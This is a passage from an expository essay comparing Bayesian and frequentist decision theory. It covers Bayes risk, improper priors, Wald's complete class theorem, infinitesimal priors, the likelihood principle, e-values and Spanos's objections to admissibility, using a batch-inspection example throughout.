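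By this identity, a Bayesian who evaluates whole rules in advance and a Bayesian who waits for the data will act the same way, and the first uses the frequentist's risk function along the way. But both sides of the equation contain the prior, so the identity connects the two camps less than it may appear to. A frequentist who won't assign a distribution to θ has to stop at the risk function. Spanos adds that the derivation treats f(x; θ) as a probability conditional on θ, and he thinks it blurs the distinction between a generic sample and the observed one.

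### Do frequentists need the average over θ anyway?

Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that a statistician sometimes has to average over both the data and the parameter θ. Their clearest example is choosing a sample size, because the planner knows neither before the experiment.

Bayarri and Berger use a model for counts, but the same problem arises with the batch. Suppose the manufacturer wants the observed proportion to have a risk of at most 0.0009 under squared error, or a typical error of three percentage points. The risk is θ(1 − θ)/n, so the number of items needed, n, depends on θ, the rate the inspection is meant to find. A best guess of 0.05 for θ gives 53 items, and an upper limit of 0.30 gives 234. Bayarri and Berger consider a single guess too dogmatic and an upper limit too conservative. They would average the risk over a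 prior, and a prior spread evenly from 0 to 0.30 gives 134 items.

They make a similar argument about confidence intervals. Textbooks describe drawing repeated samples at the same θ, but in practice a statistician uses a procedure on a series of different problems, each with its own true value. According to Bayarri and Berger, Neyman repeatedly justified the frequentist principle in this way. The share of intervals that contain the true value is then an average over parameter values as well as samples. When the coverage is 95% at every θ, the average is 95% for any mix of problems, so the averaging over parameter values is easy to overlook.

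Coverage does vary for proportions. Bayarri and Berger examine an interval that, for samples of 50, has 100% coverage at θ = 0 but only 88.4% at θ = 0.049. By the textbook definition it is an 88.4% interval. But its average coverage over a modest range of nearby values of θ is always close to 95%, which they think should satisfy a practical frequentist.

Bayarri and Berger answer the objection that somebody's problems might all have a true value of 0.049. They say that a value of such special interest calls for a test instead of an interval, and that sample sizes would vary anyway, which also smooths out the coverage. This is reasonable for a statistician with many clients, but less helpful to a factory whose fault rate is 4.9% and which always inspects 50 items. The average they recommend describes the range of problems a procedure will be used on, which is different from what a Bayesian's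 prior describes. A frequentist can accept such an average and still refuse to state a probability for the fault rate of a particular batch.

### When the integral is infinite

Losses are normally zero or more, so swapping the order of integration does not change the result. But Bayes risk cannot rank rules when it is infinite, so Robert requires the lowest Bayes risk to be finite.

Choosing a rule by minimizing its Bayes risk often fails when the prior is *improper*, meaning that its total weight is infinite and so it isn't a probability distribution. The standard example gives equal weight to every real number. Suppose X is a single measurement, normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1. After observing X = x, Bayes's theorem still gives a proper posterior, which is normal with mean x and variance 1, and under squared error the best estimate is x. But this rule has risk 1 at every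 θ, so its Bayes risk, the integral of that risk over the real line, is infinite. The Bayes risk of reporting x + 5 is also infinite, although its risk is 26 at every θ. Only minimizing the posterior expected loss for each sample still gives an answer, which statisticians call a *formal Bayes rule*.

A formal Bayes rule may be admissible, as reporting x is, but this is no longer guaranteed. Robert gives the example of estimating the square of the mean. With one measurement, the posterior expectation of θ² is x² + 1. The average of X² is already θ² + 1, so this estimate is too high by 2 on average, whatever θ is. Reporting x² − 1 removes the bias without changing the variance and lowers the risk by 4 at every θ, even though the report is sometimes negative. This could not happen with a proper prior and a finite Bayes risk, because a rule whose risk is lower by 4 everywhere would also have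 a lower average risk, which the Bayes rule already minimizes.

Whether the prior is proper is not quite the right test, though. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested weighting the fault rate θ in proportion to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. This weighting has an infinite total, and after a sample with no faults it doesn't yield a posterior. Yet the Bayes risk of X/25 is finite, because the θ(1 − θ) in its risk cancels the one in the prior and leaves 1/25, and no other rule does as well. Conversely, a proper prior can fail if the loss grows quickly enough. With a standard normal prior for θ and a squared error multiplied by exp(2θ²/3), the rule that minimises posterior expected loss is to report 1.5 times the measurement. At every θ, this rule is worse than reporting the measurement itself.

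### The complete class theorem

So far the prior has been an assumption. Wald's complete class theorem is a stronger link between the camps because it derives the prior from a principle a frequentist might accept, that one should not use a dominated rule.

The idea is easiest to see when θ has only two possible values, as in the one-item inspection. There are four rules that involve no chance:

| Rule | Risk at 0.1 | Risk at 0.5 | Is a Bayes rule if the prior probability of 0.1 is |
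|---|---|---|---|
| Always report 0.1 | 0 | 1 | at least 0.714 |
| Report 0.1 if sound, 0.5 if faulty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.217 to 0.714 |
| Always report 0.5 | 2 | 0 | at most 0.217 |
| Report 0.5 if sound, 0.1 if faulty | 1.8 | 0.5 | never |

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk at 0.1 on the horizontal axis and its risk at 0.5 on the vertical axis. An inspector may also choose between two rules at random, and the risks of that mixture lie on the straight line between the two points. The achievable points therefore fill a four-sided figure, called the *risk set*, with the four rules at its corners. Lower risk means further left and further down, so the admissible rules lie along the lower left edge, which runs from (0, 1) through (0.2, 0.5) to (2, 0).

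If a prior gives the rate 0.1 a probability of p, the Bayes risk of a rule is p times its first coordinate plus 1 − p times its second. Points with equal Bayes risk lie on a straight line with a slope of −p/(1 − p), and lines closer to the origin have lower Bayes risk. Moving the line towards the origin until it only just touches the risk set gives the Bayes rule. With p = 1/2, the slope is −1 and the last point the line touches is (0.2, 0.5), the natural rule, with the Bayes risk of 0.35 found above.

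The theorem reverses this construction. Given an admissible rule, we can draw a line through its point that has the whole risk set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the prior. The natural rule's point, (0.2, 0.5), is a corner, so many such lines pass through it. Their slopes range from −0.28 to −2.5, so the natural rule is a Bayes rule for any p between 0.217 and 0.714. Along a straight edge there is only one such line. Robert's minimax rule for this problem follows the natural rule with probability 0.87 and otherwise reports 0.5 regardless of the data. Its risk is 0.43 at both rates, and it lies on an edge with slope −0.28, so its prior gives probability 0.22 to the lower rate and 0.78 to the higher.

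*Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) gives a short proof that such a line always exists. In the region to the left of and below the chosen point, the risk is no higher at either rate. If the rule is admissible, no other point of the risk set lies in this region. Both the region and the risk set are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, and by a standard theorem in geometry, a line can separate two convex sets that only touch. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the region. Its equation therefore has two weights that are zero or positive, and dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities.

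In this argument, the prior sets the rates at which risk at one parameter value is traded for risk at another, without any reference to belief. Anyone who settles on an admissible rule has accepted some such rates, whether or not they realize it. A frequentist can accept this and still deny that the rates describe how probable each parameter value is.

### What the theorem requires

The same proof works for any finite number of parameter values, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line. Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, when the losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each parameter value some weight.

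A fault rate can take infinitely many values, and then the theorem needs further conditions. A class of rules is *complete* if some rule inside it dominates any rule outside it, and *essentially complete* if, for any rule outside, some rule inside has risk at least as low at every θ. In one of the versions that Duanmu and Roy attribute to Wald, the Bayes rules are an essentially complete class if

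- the parameter space is compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its end points;
- the probability density of the data varies continuously with both the data and θ;
- the loss varies continuously with θ, and the set of actions is compact in a similar sense;
- each prior has only one Bayes rule.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's version requires a compact parameter space, risk functions that are continuous in θ, and a risk set that includes its lower boundary. Estimating the fault rate under squared error meets these conditions, so the observed proportion X/25, which is admissible, must be a Bayes rule for some proper prior. That prior is strange, giving probability 1/2 to a batch with no faulty items and 1/2 to a batch with only faulty items. The count is then always 0 or 25, so X/25 always equals the true fault rate.

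The same prior gives no probability to counts from 1 to 24, so a Bayes rule for it can report anything after those counts. An inspector could report 24/25 after one fault and 1/25 after twenty-four and still be following a Bayes rule, although X/25 dominates that rule. A Bayes rule is guaranteed to be admissible if it is the only one for its prior. It is also guaranteed to be admissible if the prior gives weight to every part of the parameter space, the risk functions are continuous and the Bayes risk is finite.

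The theorem fails for one of the most common problems in statistics, estimating a normal mean that could be any real number. Reporting the measurement x is admissible under squared error, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any proper prior. A proper prior can't spread its probability evenly over the whole real line, so the Bayes rule shifts at least some measurements towards values with more prior probability. With a normal prior centred on zero with variance K, for instance, the Bayes rule is to report Kx/(K + 1). The factor K/(K + 1) is 10/11 when K = 10 and approaches 1 as K grows, but never reaches it.

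Wald solved this by adding the limits of Bayes rules to the class. In the modern form of the result, which Duanmu and Roy credit to Lawrence Brown, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules whose priors each involve only finitely many parameter values. This requires, among other things, a loss that is strictly convex and grows without bound as the estimate moves away from the true value. But the enlarged class also includes inadmissible rules. Charles Stein showed that when there are three or more normal means to estimate at once, reporting the measurements is still a limit of Bayes rules but is no longer admissible. For exponential families, a large group of models that includes the normal and the binomial, admissible estimates are also formal Bayes rules under suitable conditions, if improper priors are allowed.

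### Infinitesimal priors

Duanmu and Roy instead keep priors that add up to 1 and enlarge the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, which adds *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and their infinitely large reciprocals. A normal prior can then have an infinite variance K. Under this prior, the average risk of reporting x is 1 and the lowest possible average is K/(K + 1), so the difference, 1/(K + 1), is infinitesimal. More generally, Duanmu and Roy prove that a rule with finite risk has a Bayes risk within an infinitesimal of the best under some prior of this kind if and only if no other rule beats it by some fixed amount at every θ.

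*Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) extends this to admissibility itself. It shows that a rule is admissible if and only if it has the lowest Bayes risk, among ordinary rules, under a prior that gives every parameter value a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. A rule with the lowest Bayes risk must be admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have lower risk at some θ, and even an infinitesimal weight on that θ would give the dominating rule a lower average risk. The converse is harder to prove. It requires no compactness or continuity, but the rules must have finite risk and the statistician must be free to mix them at random.

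In the normal example, x beats every other rule only because the comparison is restricted to ordinary rules. The rule Kx/(K + 1) has a slightly lower average risk, but K is infinite, so the rule can't be written in ordinary numbers. Multiplying x by any ordinary constant other than 1, even 0.999, gives an infinite average risk.

This settles the mathematical question of how closely admissibility and Bayes rules are related. It gives weaker support to the claim that everyone who acts sensibly has a prior, because a normal prior with infinite variance gives only an infinitesimal probability to the mean lying between minus a billion and a billion, and nobody measuring a real quantity believes that.

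### Which Bayes rule?

The blog post *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)* presents the complete class theorem as a reason a frequentist might prefer posterior distributions to confidence intervals. According to Spanos, others have concluded from the theorem that a practical way to find a good frequentist procedure is to work out the Bayes rule for a reasonable prior and then check how that rule performs over repeated samples.

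In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt objects that the theorem guarantees a better Bayes rule exists without identifying it, and that the better rule may still be a poor one. He compares Bayes rules to local optima. Knowing all the local optima doesn't tell you which is best, and he would rather have a rule that is close to the best one, even if it could be improved, than a local optimum far from it.

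The batch example supports his point. An inspector who always reports 0.12 without looking at the items is following an admissible Bayes rule, and so is one who reports (X + 2)/125, whatever the true fault rate is. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the observed proportion to either. However, his comparison with mountains is slightly too favourable to his own side, because peaks can be ranked by height, whereas risk functions that cross can't be ranked until somebody chooses a prior or another criterion, such as the largest risk.

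Even the guaranteed improvement can be hard to find. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi point out that nobody can check every possible prior to find out whether a given rule is admissible. Duanmu and colleagues mention the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines samples from several normal distributions with the same mean. Statisticians had studied it thoroughly, but in 2021 they still didn't know whether it was admissible.

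Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who defends Bayesian reasoning as a general theory of knowledge, replied in the comments on Steinhardt's essay. He admitted that he understood this theorem least of those he relied on, but thought it did show that non-Bayesian rules give intrinsically wrong answers. He would accept the criticism if the Bayes rule were superior only in an unfair way, like a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket. Always reporting 0.12 is such a plan, since it is unbeatable if the rate happens to be 0.12. But no such plan can dominate the observed proportion, because a dominating rule has to do at least as well at every θ. Yudkowsky is therefore right that being dominated is a real defect. His conclusion goes too far if it covers every method that frequentists use, since many of them are not dominated and the theorem gives no reason to reject those.

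The theorem offers practical guidance in at least one situation. Suppose the one-item inspector has two advisers, one certain that the fault rate is 0.1 and the other certain that it is 0.5. Each recommends always reporting the rate they believe in, which is an admissible rule. Tossing a coin to decide which adviser to follow gives a risk of 1 at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher. The natural rule dominates this, with risks of 0.2 and 0.5. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi argue for combining the advisers' priors instead of their rules. Averaging the two priors gives each rate a probability of 1/2, and the Bayes rule for that prior is the natural rule. The inspector still has to decide how much weight each adviser deserves.

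Steinhardt would choose a rule by a criterion such as minimax, which gives a single rule with a guarantee. He remarks that many frequentist methods correspond to a Bayes rule for some prior, but that the frequentist has also told him how to find a prior he would be happy with. For the fault rate under squared error, though, minimax leads to the Beta(2.5, 2.5) prior. Few manufacturers would be happy with that prior, because it almost rules out fault rates below one in ten.

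## Should a conclusion depend on samples that were not observed?

Risk and coverage average over every sample the model could have produced. This is natural before an inspection, because nobody knows which sample will turn up. Afterwards the inspector has one sample, but the average still includes all the others. In *Exploration of Old Ideas*, Kadane argues that an inference should not depend on results that could have occurred but did not.

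### One rule, two reports

Suppose a scale is always wrong by exactly one gram, and each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone weighs the same object twice, and the two errors are independent. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) gives this example without the scale. Readings of 49 and 51 grams can only come from a weight of 50. Two readings of 51 could come from a weight of 50 or 52, and are equally probable under both. A natural rule is to report the midpoint if the readings differ, and one gram less than the reading if they agree.

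For every weight θ, the four possible pairs of readings are equally probable, and the rule is wrong only when both readings are low. It is therefore right 75% of the time, so a frequentist can report its answer with 75% confidence. But the answer is always right when the readings differ and right only half the time when they agree.

A Bayesian with a flat prior can use the same rule. After readings of 49 and 51, the posterior puts all its probability on 50. After two readings of 51, it puts half on 50 and half on 52, so reporting 50 is as good as reporting 52. The Bayesian therefore reports a probability of 100% or 50%, depending on the readings, rather than 75%.

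If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the rule's risk is 0.25 at every θ. The rule is never wrong when the readings differ and is wrong half the time when they agree, but the risk function contains only the average. The difference between the two cases affects the risk if the action includes a stated confidence. Berger and Wolpert suggest using the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, as the loss. Always stating 75% then has a risk of 0.1875, while stating 100% when the readings differ and 50% when they agree has a risk of 0.125. Both figures hold at every θ, so always stating 75% is inadmissible, even by a frequentist's average over samples.

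In many standard problems the disagreement has no practical effect. Berger (2003) notes that Fisher, Neyman and the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys all accepted the same 95% interval for a normal mean and disagreed only about what it meant.

### Conditioning on part of the sample

A frequentist can reply that 75% is the average over the wrong set of samples. The two readings agree half the time whatever the weight θ is. Statisticians call a feature *ancillary* if, like this one, its distribution does not depend on θ. Fisher recommended averaging only over samples that share the ancillary feature with the observed one. Among pairs of readings that agree, the rule is right 50% of the time at every θ, and among pairs that differ it is always right. These are still frequencies over repeated samples, and they require no prior.

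The same method works for the interval between two uniform observations from section one. When the observations are 0.8 apart, θ must lie within 0.1 of their midpoint, and a conditional 50% interval extends 0.05 on each side of it.

Conditioning can also improve tests. Berger and Wolpert consider one measurement from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of either −1 or 1. A test that rejects −1 when the measurement is positive has an error probability of 2.3% under either hypothesis. But a measurement of 0.1 hardly favours either mean, while a measurement of 1 is four standard deviations from −1. The measurement's distance from zero has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so a frequentist can condition on it. The conditional error probability is 31% for a measurement of 0.1 and about 1 in 3,000 for a measurement of 1. A Bayesian with equal prior probabilities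 would report the same numbers.

The best-known argument for conditioning comes from the statistician David Cox. In Berger's (2025) version, an employee is randomly given either a new instrument, whose measurements have a variance of 1, or an old one, with a variance of 3. The variance over both possibilities is 2, but it would be odd to report 2 when the employee knows which instrument was used. Kadane points out that Cox's example also challenges the usual way of choosing between valid confidence intervals, which is to minimize their average length. If one instrument has a standard deviation 100 times the other's, the 95% interval with the shortest average length has 99.9% coverage with the good instrument and only 90% with the poor one. It is about 15% shorter on average than separate 95% intervals for each instrument would be. But a scientist who has the poor instrument does not benefit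 from the higher coverage the good one would have given.

It isn't always clear what to condition on. Berger and Wolpert describe an instrument that measures a quantity θ between 0 and 1 exactly, except that with probability θ it wrongly reads zero. Any positive reading is correct, so we would like to condition on the reading being positive. However, the probability of a positive reading is 1 − θ, which depends on θ, so whether the reading is positive is not ancillary, and no ancillary feature separates positive readings from zeros. Berger and Wolpert also ask why someone who has seen the whole sample should condition on one feature of it and ignore the rest.

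Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, rejects the two-observation example. He objects that the set of possible observations depends on θ, which standard frequentist theory excludes, and that the resulting interval would never meet the theory's requirements, such as becoming more precise as the sample grows. He also argues that saying "θ is 50 with probability one half" after two readings of 51 assigns a probability to a fixed constant. This criticism applies to the Bayesian's report but not to the conditional frequentist's, which concerns how often the rule is right among readings that agree. The 75% is a legitimate coverage probability, since it comes from counting four equally probable samples. Spanos is right that the example is peculiar. With ten readings, the chance that they all agree is only 1 in 512. But Cox's instruments raise the same problem with ordinary normal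 measurements.

### The likelihood principle

Conditioning on the entire sample leaves no other samples to average over. According to the *likelihood principle*, all the information an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood function for the observed data, and two proportional likelihood functions carry the same information.

The inspector in section one decided in advance to draw 25 items and found 3 faulty. Suppose a second inspector planned to keep drawing until the third faulty item, which turned out to be the 25th. The likelihood is 2300 θ³(1 − θ)²² under the first plan and 276 θ³(1 − θ)²² under the second. These are proportional, so under the likelihood principle both inspectors should draw the same conclusion about the batch. A frequentist gives them different intervals. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.025 to 0.312 under the first plan. The same method gives 0.025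 to 0.270 under the second, because the other samples that could have occurred are different.

Rougier proves that Bayes rules obey the principle. If the two inspectors have the same prior and loss function, the constants 2300 and 276 cancel in Bayes's theorem, so the same action minimises the posterior expected loss for both. This requires a prior that does not depend on the sampling plan. Berger and Wolpert point out that Jeffreys's rule for choosing a prior without using prior knowledge gives a different prior for each plan. The resulting posterior mean is 0.135 under the first plan and 0.118 under the second.

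Frequentists also have reason to accept the principle, because in 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that Berger describes as core components of frequentist theory at the time. If a coin toss decides which plan an inspector follows, then by the *conditionality principle* the conclusion should depend only on the plan actually followed, as in Cox's example. By the *sufficiency principle*, the inspector can ignore any detail that provides no further information about θ. Once we know that the inspection ended with the third fault at item 25, the two plans are equally probable at every θ, so the coin's result adds no information about θ. The conclusion must therefore be the same under both plans.

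Berger and Wolpert add an argument from risk. The only unbiased estimate is 3/25, or 0.12, under the first plan and 2/24, or 0.083, under the second. If the inspector who tosses the coin reports these estimates, the rule is inadmissible under squared-error loss. When the third fault comes at item 25, reporting their average, 0.102, instead reduces the expected squared error in those cases by 0.00034, whatever the fault rate. This argument also relies on the conditionality principle, because it assumes the inspector would use each plan's usual estimate after the coin toss.

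Frequentists can avoid the conclusion by rejecting conditionality. Berger and Wolpert attribute this position to Neyman, who cared only about how a procedure performs in repeated use. They consider it logically sound but unappealing to scientists, who do experiments to learn about a particular θ. Mayo, who disputes Birnbaum's proof, points out that he later rejected the likelihood principle himself. According to Berger and Wolpert, he came to prefer the *confidence principle*, which requires a method's long-run accuracy to be at least as good as its stated accuracy.

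The conflict matters in practice when researchers can decide whether to continue an experiment. Berger and Wolpert imagine a scientist with 100 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. If the scientist would have collected another 100 observations had the result not been significant, a frequentist who uses the same cutoff at both stages must raise it to 2.18 standard errors, and the result is no longer significant. Under the likelihood principle, the plan to collect more data is irrelevant. But without the adjustment, a scientist with two chances to reject a true hypothesis would do so about 8% of the time.

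### Choosing the loss after seeing the data

So far the loss function has been fixed before the data arrive. In practice, people often learn the loss from a decision only later, or change their plans because of the data.

This causes no difficulty for a Bayesian. After 3 faults in 25 items, the uniform prior leads to a mean fault rate of 0.148. The manufacturer in section two would expect to pay $14,800 in refunds if it shipped the batch, so it would scrap the batch at a cost of $10,000. If a customer then offers to take the batch with refunds at half the usual rate, the expected cost of shipping falls to $7,400 and the manufacturer ships, though the posterior stays the same. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the posterior expected loss also minimises the Bayes risk, however the loss function depends on the data. As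 in section three, the best action for each sample can be found separately, so it doesn't matter if each sample comes with its own loss function.

A frequentist test does not have this freedom. It often uses a *p-value*, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the *null hypothesis* under test is true. A test at level α rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most α. Rejecting a true null hypothesis at level α can be assigned a type I loss of 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. A test at a fixed level then has an expected type I loss of at most α × 1/α = 1.

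Now suppose a researcher rejects at the 1% level if the p-value is at most 0.01, and otherwise at the 5% level if it is at most 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true and the data are continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected type I loss is therefore

0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8,

although only 1 is allowed. Adding the 0.1% level raises it to 2.7. If the researcher always uses the p-value itself as the level, the expected loss is infinite.

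*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows that the problem can arise even if the losses are known in advance. A health authority may vaccinate nobody, everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, the last three actions have losses of 20, 100 and 500. Suppose the authority chooses the most drastic action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. Its expected loss is then 2.6 if the vaccine doesn't work. The expected loss is the same if officials look at the p-value first and propose only the most drastic programme that this rule would accept. The authority usually can't correct for such a choice, because nobody knows what the officials would have proposed if the data had been different.

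### How e-values keep the expected loss bounded

Grünwald's solution is to replace the p-value with an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. The statistician may reject only if the e-value is at least as large as the type I loss. For a test at level α, this means an e-value of at least 1/α. When several actions are possible, the statistician takes the most drastic one that meets this condition.

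The type I loss then never exceeds the e-value for any sample, however the loss function was chosen. The e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the expected type I loss is also at most 1. Conversely, for any rule with this guarantee, the largest type I loss it could incur on each sample is an e-value.

The researcher with two levels can use an e-value that equals 100 if the p-value is at most 0.005, 20 if it is between 0.005 and 0.03, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.005 × 100 + 0.025 × 20 = 1. The researcher may then reject at the 1% level when the p-value is at most 0.005 and at the 5% level when it is at most 0.03, which are both stricter cutoffs than usual. An ordinary 5% test corresponds to an e-value of 20 when the p-value is at most 0.05 and 0 otherwise, but a researcher who uses it can never reject at the 1% level, however extreme the data are. The researcher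 has to choose between such e-values before seeing the data.

If the null hypothesis and the alternative each specify a single distribution, the likelihood ratio is also an e-value. Its expected value under the null hypothesis f₀ is

Σₓ f₀(x) × f₁(x)/f₀(x) = Σₓ f₁(x) = 1.

Suppose the inspector tests a fault rate of 0.3 against an alternative of 0.1. After 3 faults in 25 items, the likelihood ratio is (1/3)³ × (9/7)²², or about 9.3. The ratio is the same whether the inspector planned to draw 25 items or to stop at the third fault, because the constants cancel. The p-value, however, is 0.033 under the first plan and 0.012 under the second. The likelihood ratio therefore satisfies the likelihood principle, but its guarantee, which holds under both plans, is an average over samples. If 25 more items also included 3 faults, the inspector could multiply the two likelihood ratios, which are e-values,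 to get 87, even if the decision to continue depended on the first result.

Grünwald also proves a result similar to Wald's complete class theorem. He calls a rule admissible if it keeps the expected type I loss within the limit and no other rule that does so is always at least as drastic and sometimes more so. Every admissible rule can be obtained by choosing some e-value and taking the most drastic action it permits. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

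Chugg and colleagues compare tests with two actions, accept and reject, by their expected type II loss. For a single null distribution and a single alternative, they find that if the comparison allows the loss to depend on the data in any way, nearly any e-value with an expected value of exactly 1 produces an admissible test. They call this result "disappointingly liberal". It resembles the difficulty in section three, where there were too many Bayes rules to choose from.

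They get a more useful result by comparing type II losses only for loss functions that do not depend on the data, while still limiting the type I loss for those that do. For continuous data and tests that never randomise, a test is then admissible if and only if it comes from an e-value that

- has an expected value of exactly 1 under the null hypothesis,
- takes no values other than 0 and the possible type I losses,
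- never decreases as the likelihood ratio increases.

The test with cutoffs at 0.005 and 0.03 meets these conditions if its p-value falls as the likelihood ratio rises. When there is only one possible loss, the theorem reduces to Neyman and Pearson's result that the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful.

### What the guarantee costs

E-values usually require more data than p-values. The inspector's p-value of 0.033 is small enough to reject a fault rate of 0.3 at a fixed 5% level, but the e-value of 9.3 is less than half the required 20. For a normal mean, Grünwald's 95% interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, so it needs nearly twice as many observations to be equally precise. Suitable e-values are also not yet available for some common regression models, since systematic work on them began only in 2019.

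The guarantee is also different because it limits an expected loss rather than the probability of an error, and some frequentists deny that an expected loss is an error in their sense. Chugg and colleagues describe an epidemiologist who would reject at any level up to 10%, depending on the p-value. If the p-value is 0.01, the epidemiologist may report a 1% level, but the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is 10%. With an e-value, false rejections at strict levels, which have large losses, are rare enough to keep the expected loss within the limit, but the reported level is still not an error probability.

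Grünwald therefore warns against reading the inverse of an e-value as the probability that this particular rejection is wrong. That would require a posterior probability and a prior one can trust. He calls his approach "quasi-conditional" because the decision may depend on the observed data in any way, but he still evaluates it by averaging over all possible samples. The limit on the expected loss also must not depend on the data. He suggests setting it to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted.

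Chugg and colleagues regard the freedom to choose the loss after seeing the data as a great benefit of Bayesian decision theory, which needs no new machinery to provide it. The drawback is that Bayesians cannot limit type I errors without relying on a prior. Grünwald shows how serious this can be with a single normal measurement and a flat prior, for which the 95% credible and confidence intervals are identical. Suppose a Bayesian always reports the shortest interval, centred on the measurement, that keeps the posterior expected loss from missing θ at 1. Someone who sees the measurement first can set the loss so that this interval stops just short of zero. The posterior expected loss is 1 every time, but if θ is zero, the interval always misses it and the average loss over samples is infinite. The Bayesian can reply that θ is very unlikely to be exactly zero, but that does not reduce the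 loss if θ is zero.

Bayesian decision theory also treats type I and type II losses alike, whereas Neyman and Pearson limit type I errors first. Chugg and colleagues show that a Bayesian can imitate this by multiplying every type I loss by a large enough constant. The resulting rule keeps the expected type I loss within the limit, but only on average over the prior for the parameter values in the null hypothesis. E-values keep it within the limit at every parameter value in the null hypothesis.

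## Does "for all parameter values" misdescribe frequentist inference?

Risk functions, minimax rules and admissibility all refer to every possible value of θ. Spanos objects that a frequentist judges a method by its capacity to find the true value θ*, which generated the data, and that "no other value is relevant".

### The objection

Spanos (2012) first made the argument in a manuscript that accepts expected loss for industrial quality control and rejects it for science. His 2017 chapter develops it from two definitions of mean squared error. The first, which he credits to Fisher, is the average of (estimate − θ*)², where θ* is the true value, so an estimator has a single mean squared error. The second is the average of (estimate − θ)² for every θ, which is the risk function under squared-error loss. Spanos complains that textbooks adopt one definition and ignore the other. He says the difference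 matters because a decision theorist who uses the second will choose a rule for its low largest or average risk, whatever the value of θ*.

Spanos argues that frequentist estimation relies on "factual" reasoning, which is about how the estimate varies from sample to sample when θ equals its true value, θ*. Testing, he says, relies on "hypothetical" reasoning, which is about how a test statistic would vary if θ had one of the values under test. He denies that either kind is about all the values in the parameter space.

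He also distinguishes losses from errors. Type I error and coverage probabilities measure how reliably a procedure leads to correct conclusions, whereas an expected loss, he argues, belongs to a particular value of θ and depends on information from outside the data. He therefore denies that risk is a frequentist error, and he would make *consistency*, rather than admissibility, the minimum requirement for an estimator. A consistent estimator converges on the true value as the sample grows without limit.

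### A guarantee about an unknown value

Suppose the inspector wants to know the mean squared error of the observed proportion, X/25, at the true fault rate θ*. It is θ*(1 − θ*)/25, which cannot be calculated without knowing θ*. The inspector can instead report the risk function, which gives the error at every possible fault rate, or its largest value, 0.01, which the error does not exceed at any fault rate.

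Spanos uses an easier example, the mean of n measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1. A statistician can say that its mean squared error is 1/n without knowing the true value θ*, but only because the error has the same distribution at every θ. Spanos instead takes the example as evidence that factual reasoning avoids the need to know θ*.

Coverage has the same structure. Spanos writes that a confidence interval covers the true mean, "whatever that happens to be", with the stated probability. Since the true mean is unknown, this guarantee must hold for every value it could take. The coverage of the interval for proportions in section three varies with the fault rate. It has a definite value at θ*, but an inspector who doesn't know θ* can only quote the lowest coverage over all fault rates. Unbiasedness must also hold at every θ. In testing, the level of a test of "θ is at most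 0.1" is its largest type I error probability over all fault rates in that range. The test that Spanos presents as optimal is "uniformly most powerful", where "uniformly" means at every value in the alternative.

Spanos tries to settle the matter with "elementary logic". He claims that "there exists a θ* in Θ", where Θ is the parameter space, is equivalent to "not for all θ outside Θ", and that "for all θ in Θ" is equivalent to "there exists no θ* outside Θ". Neither equivalence is a rule of logic. The formulas contain no property for the quantifiers to apply to, and they wrongly negate membership of Θ. The correct rule is that some θ in Θ has a property if and only if not every θ in Θ lacks it.

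The corrected rule does not support the objection. Spanos is right that "there exists" and "for all" are different, but a frequentist uses both. Under the model, some value θ* in Θ generated the data. Someone who knows only this has to show that a method works throughout Θ to be sure that it works at θ*.

The contrast between errors and losses is no stronger. Spanos writes the type II error probability as β(θ₁), a function of the parameter value, and risk is also a function of the parameter value. Under the 0-or-1 loss in section two, a test's risk function consists of its error probabilities. An estimate equal to θ* has zero loss under squared error and every other usual loss, contrary to Spanos's claim that the risk function will "penalize" a procedure for pinpointing θ*.

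A narrower version of this complaint is correct. Minimax and Bayes risk both let a rule's performance at parameter values other than the true one affect the choice of rule. For instance, the minimax estimate in section two does badly at low fault rates because it guards against a rate of one half. But anyone choosing a rule in advance has to consider those other values. A frequentist who insists on an unbiased estimate does too, because the estimate must also be right on average when the rate is one half.

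### The constant 7405926

Spanos has a better argument against admissibility. His "crystal ball" estimator ignores n measurements from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and always reports 7405926. Its squared error is (θ − 7405926)², which is below the sample mean's expected squared error of 1/n only if θ is within 1/√n of 7405926. With 25 measurements, θ would have to be within 0.2 of that number. Yet both this estimator and the sample mean are admissible.

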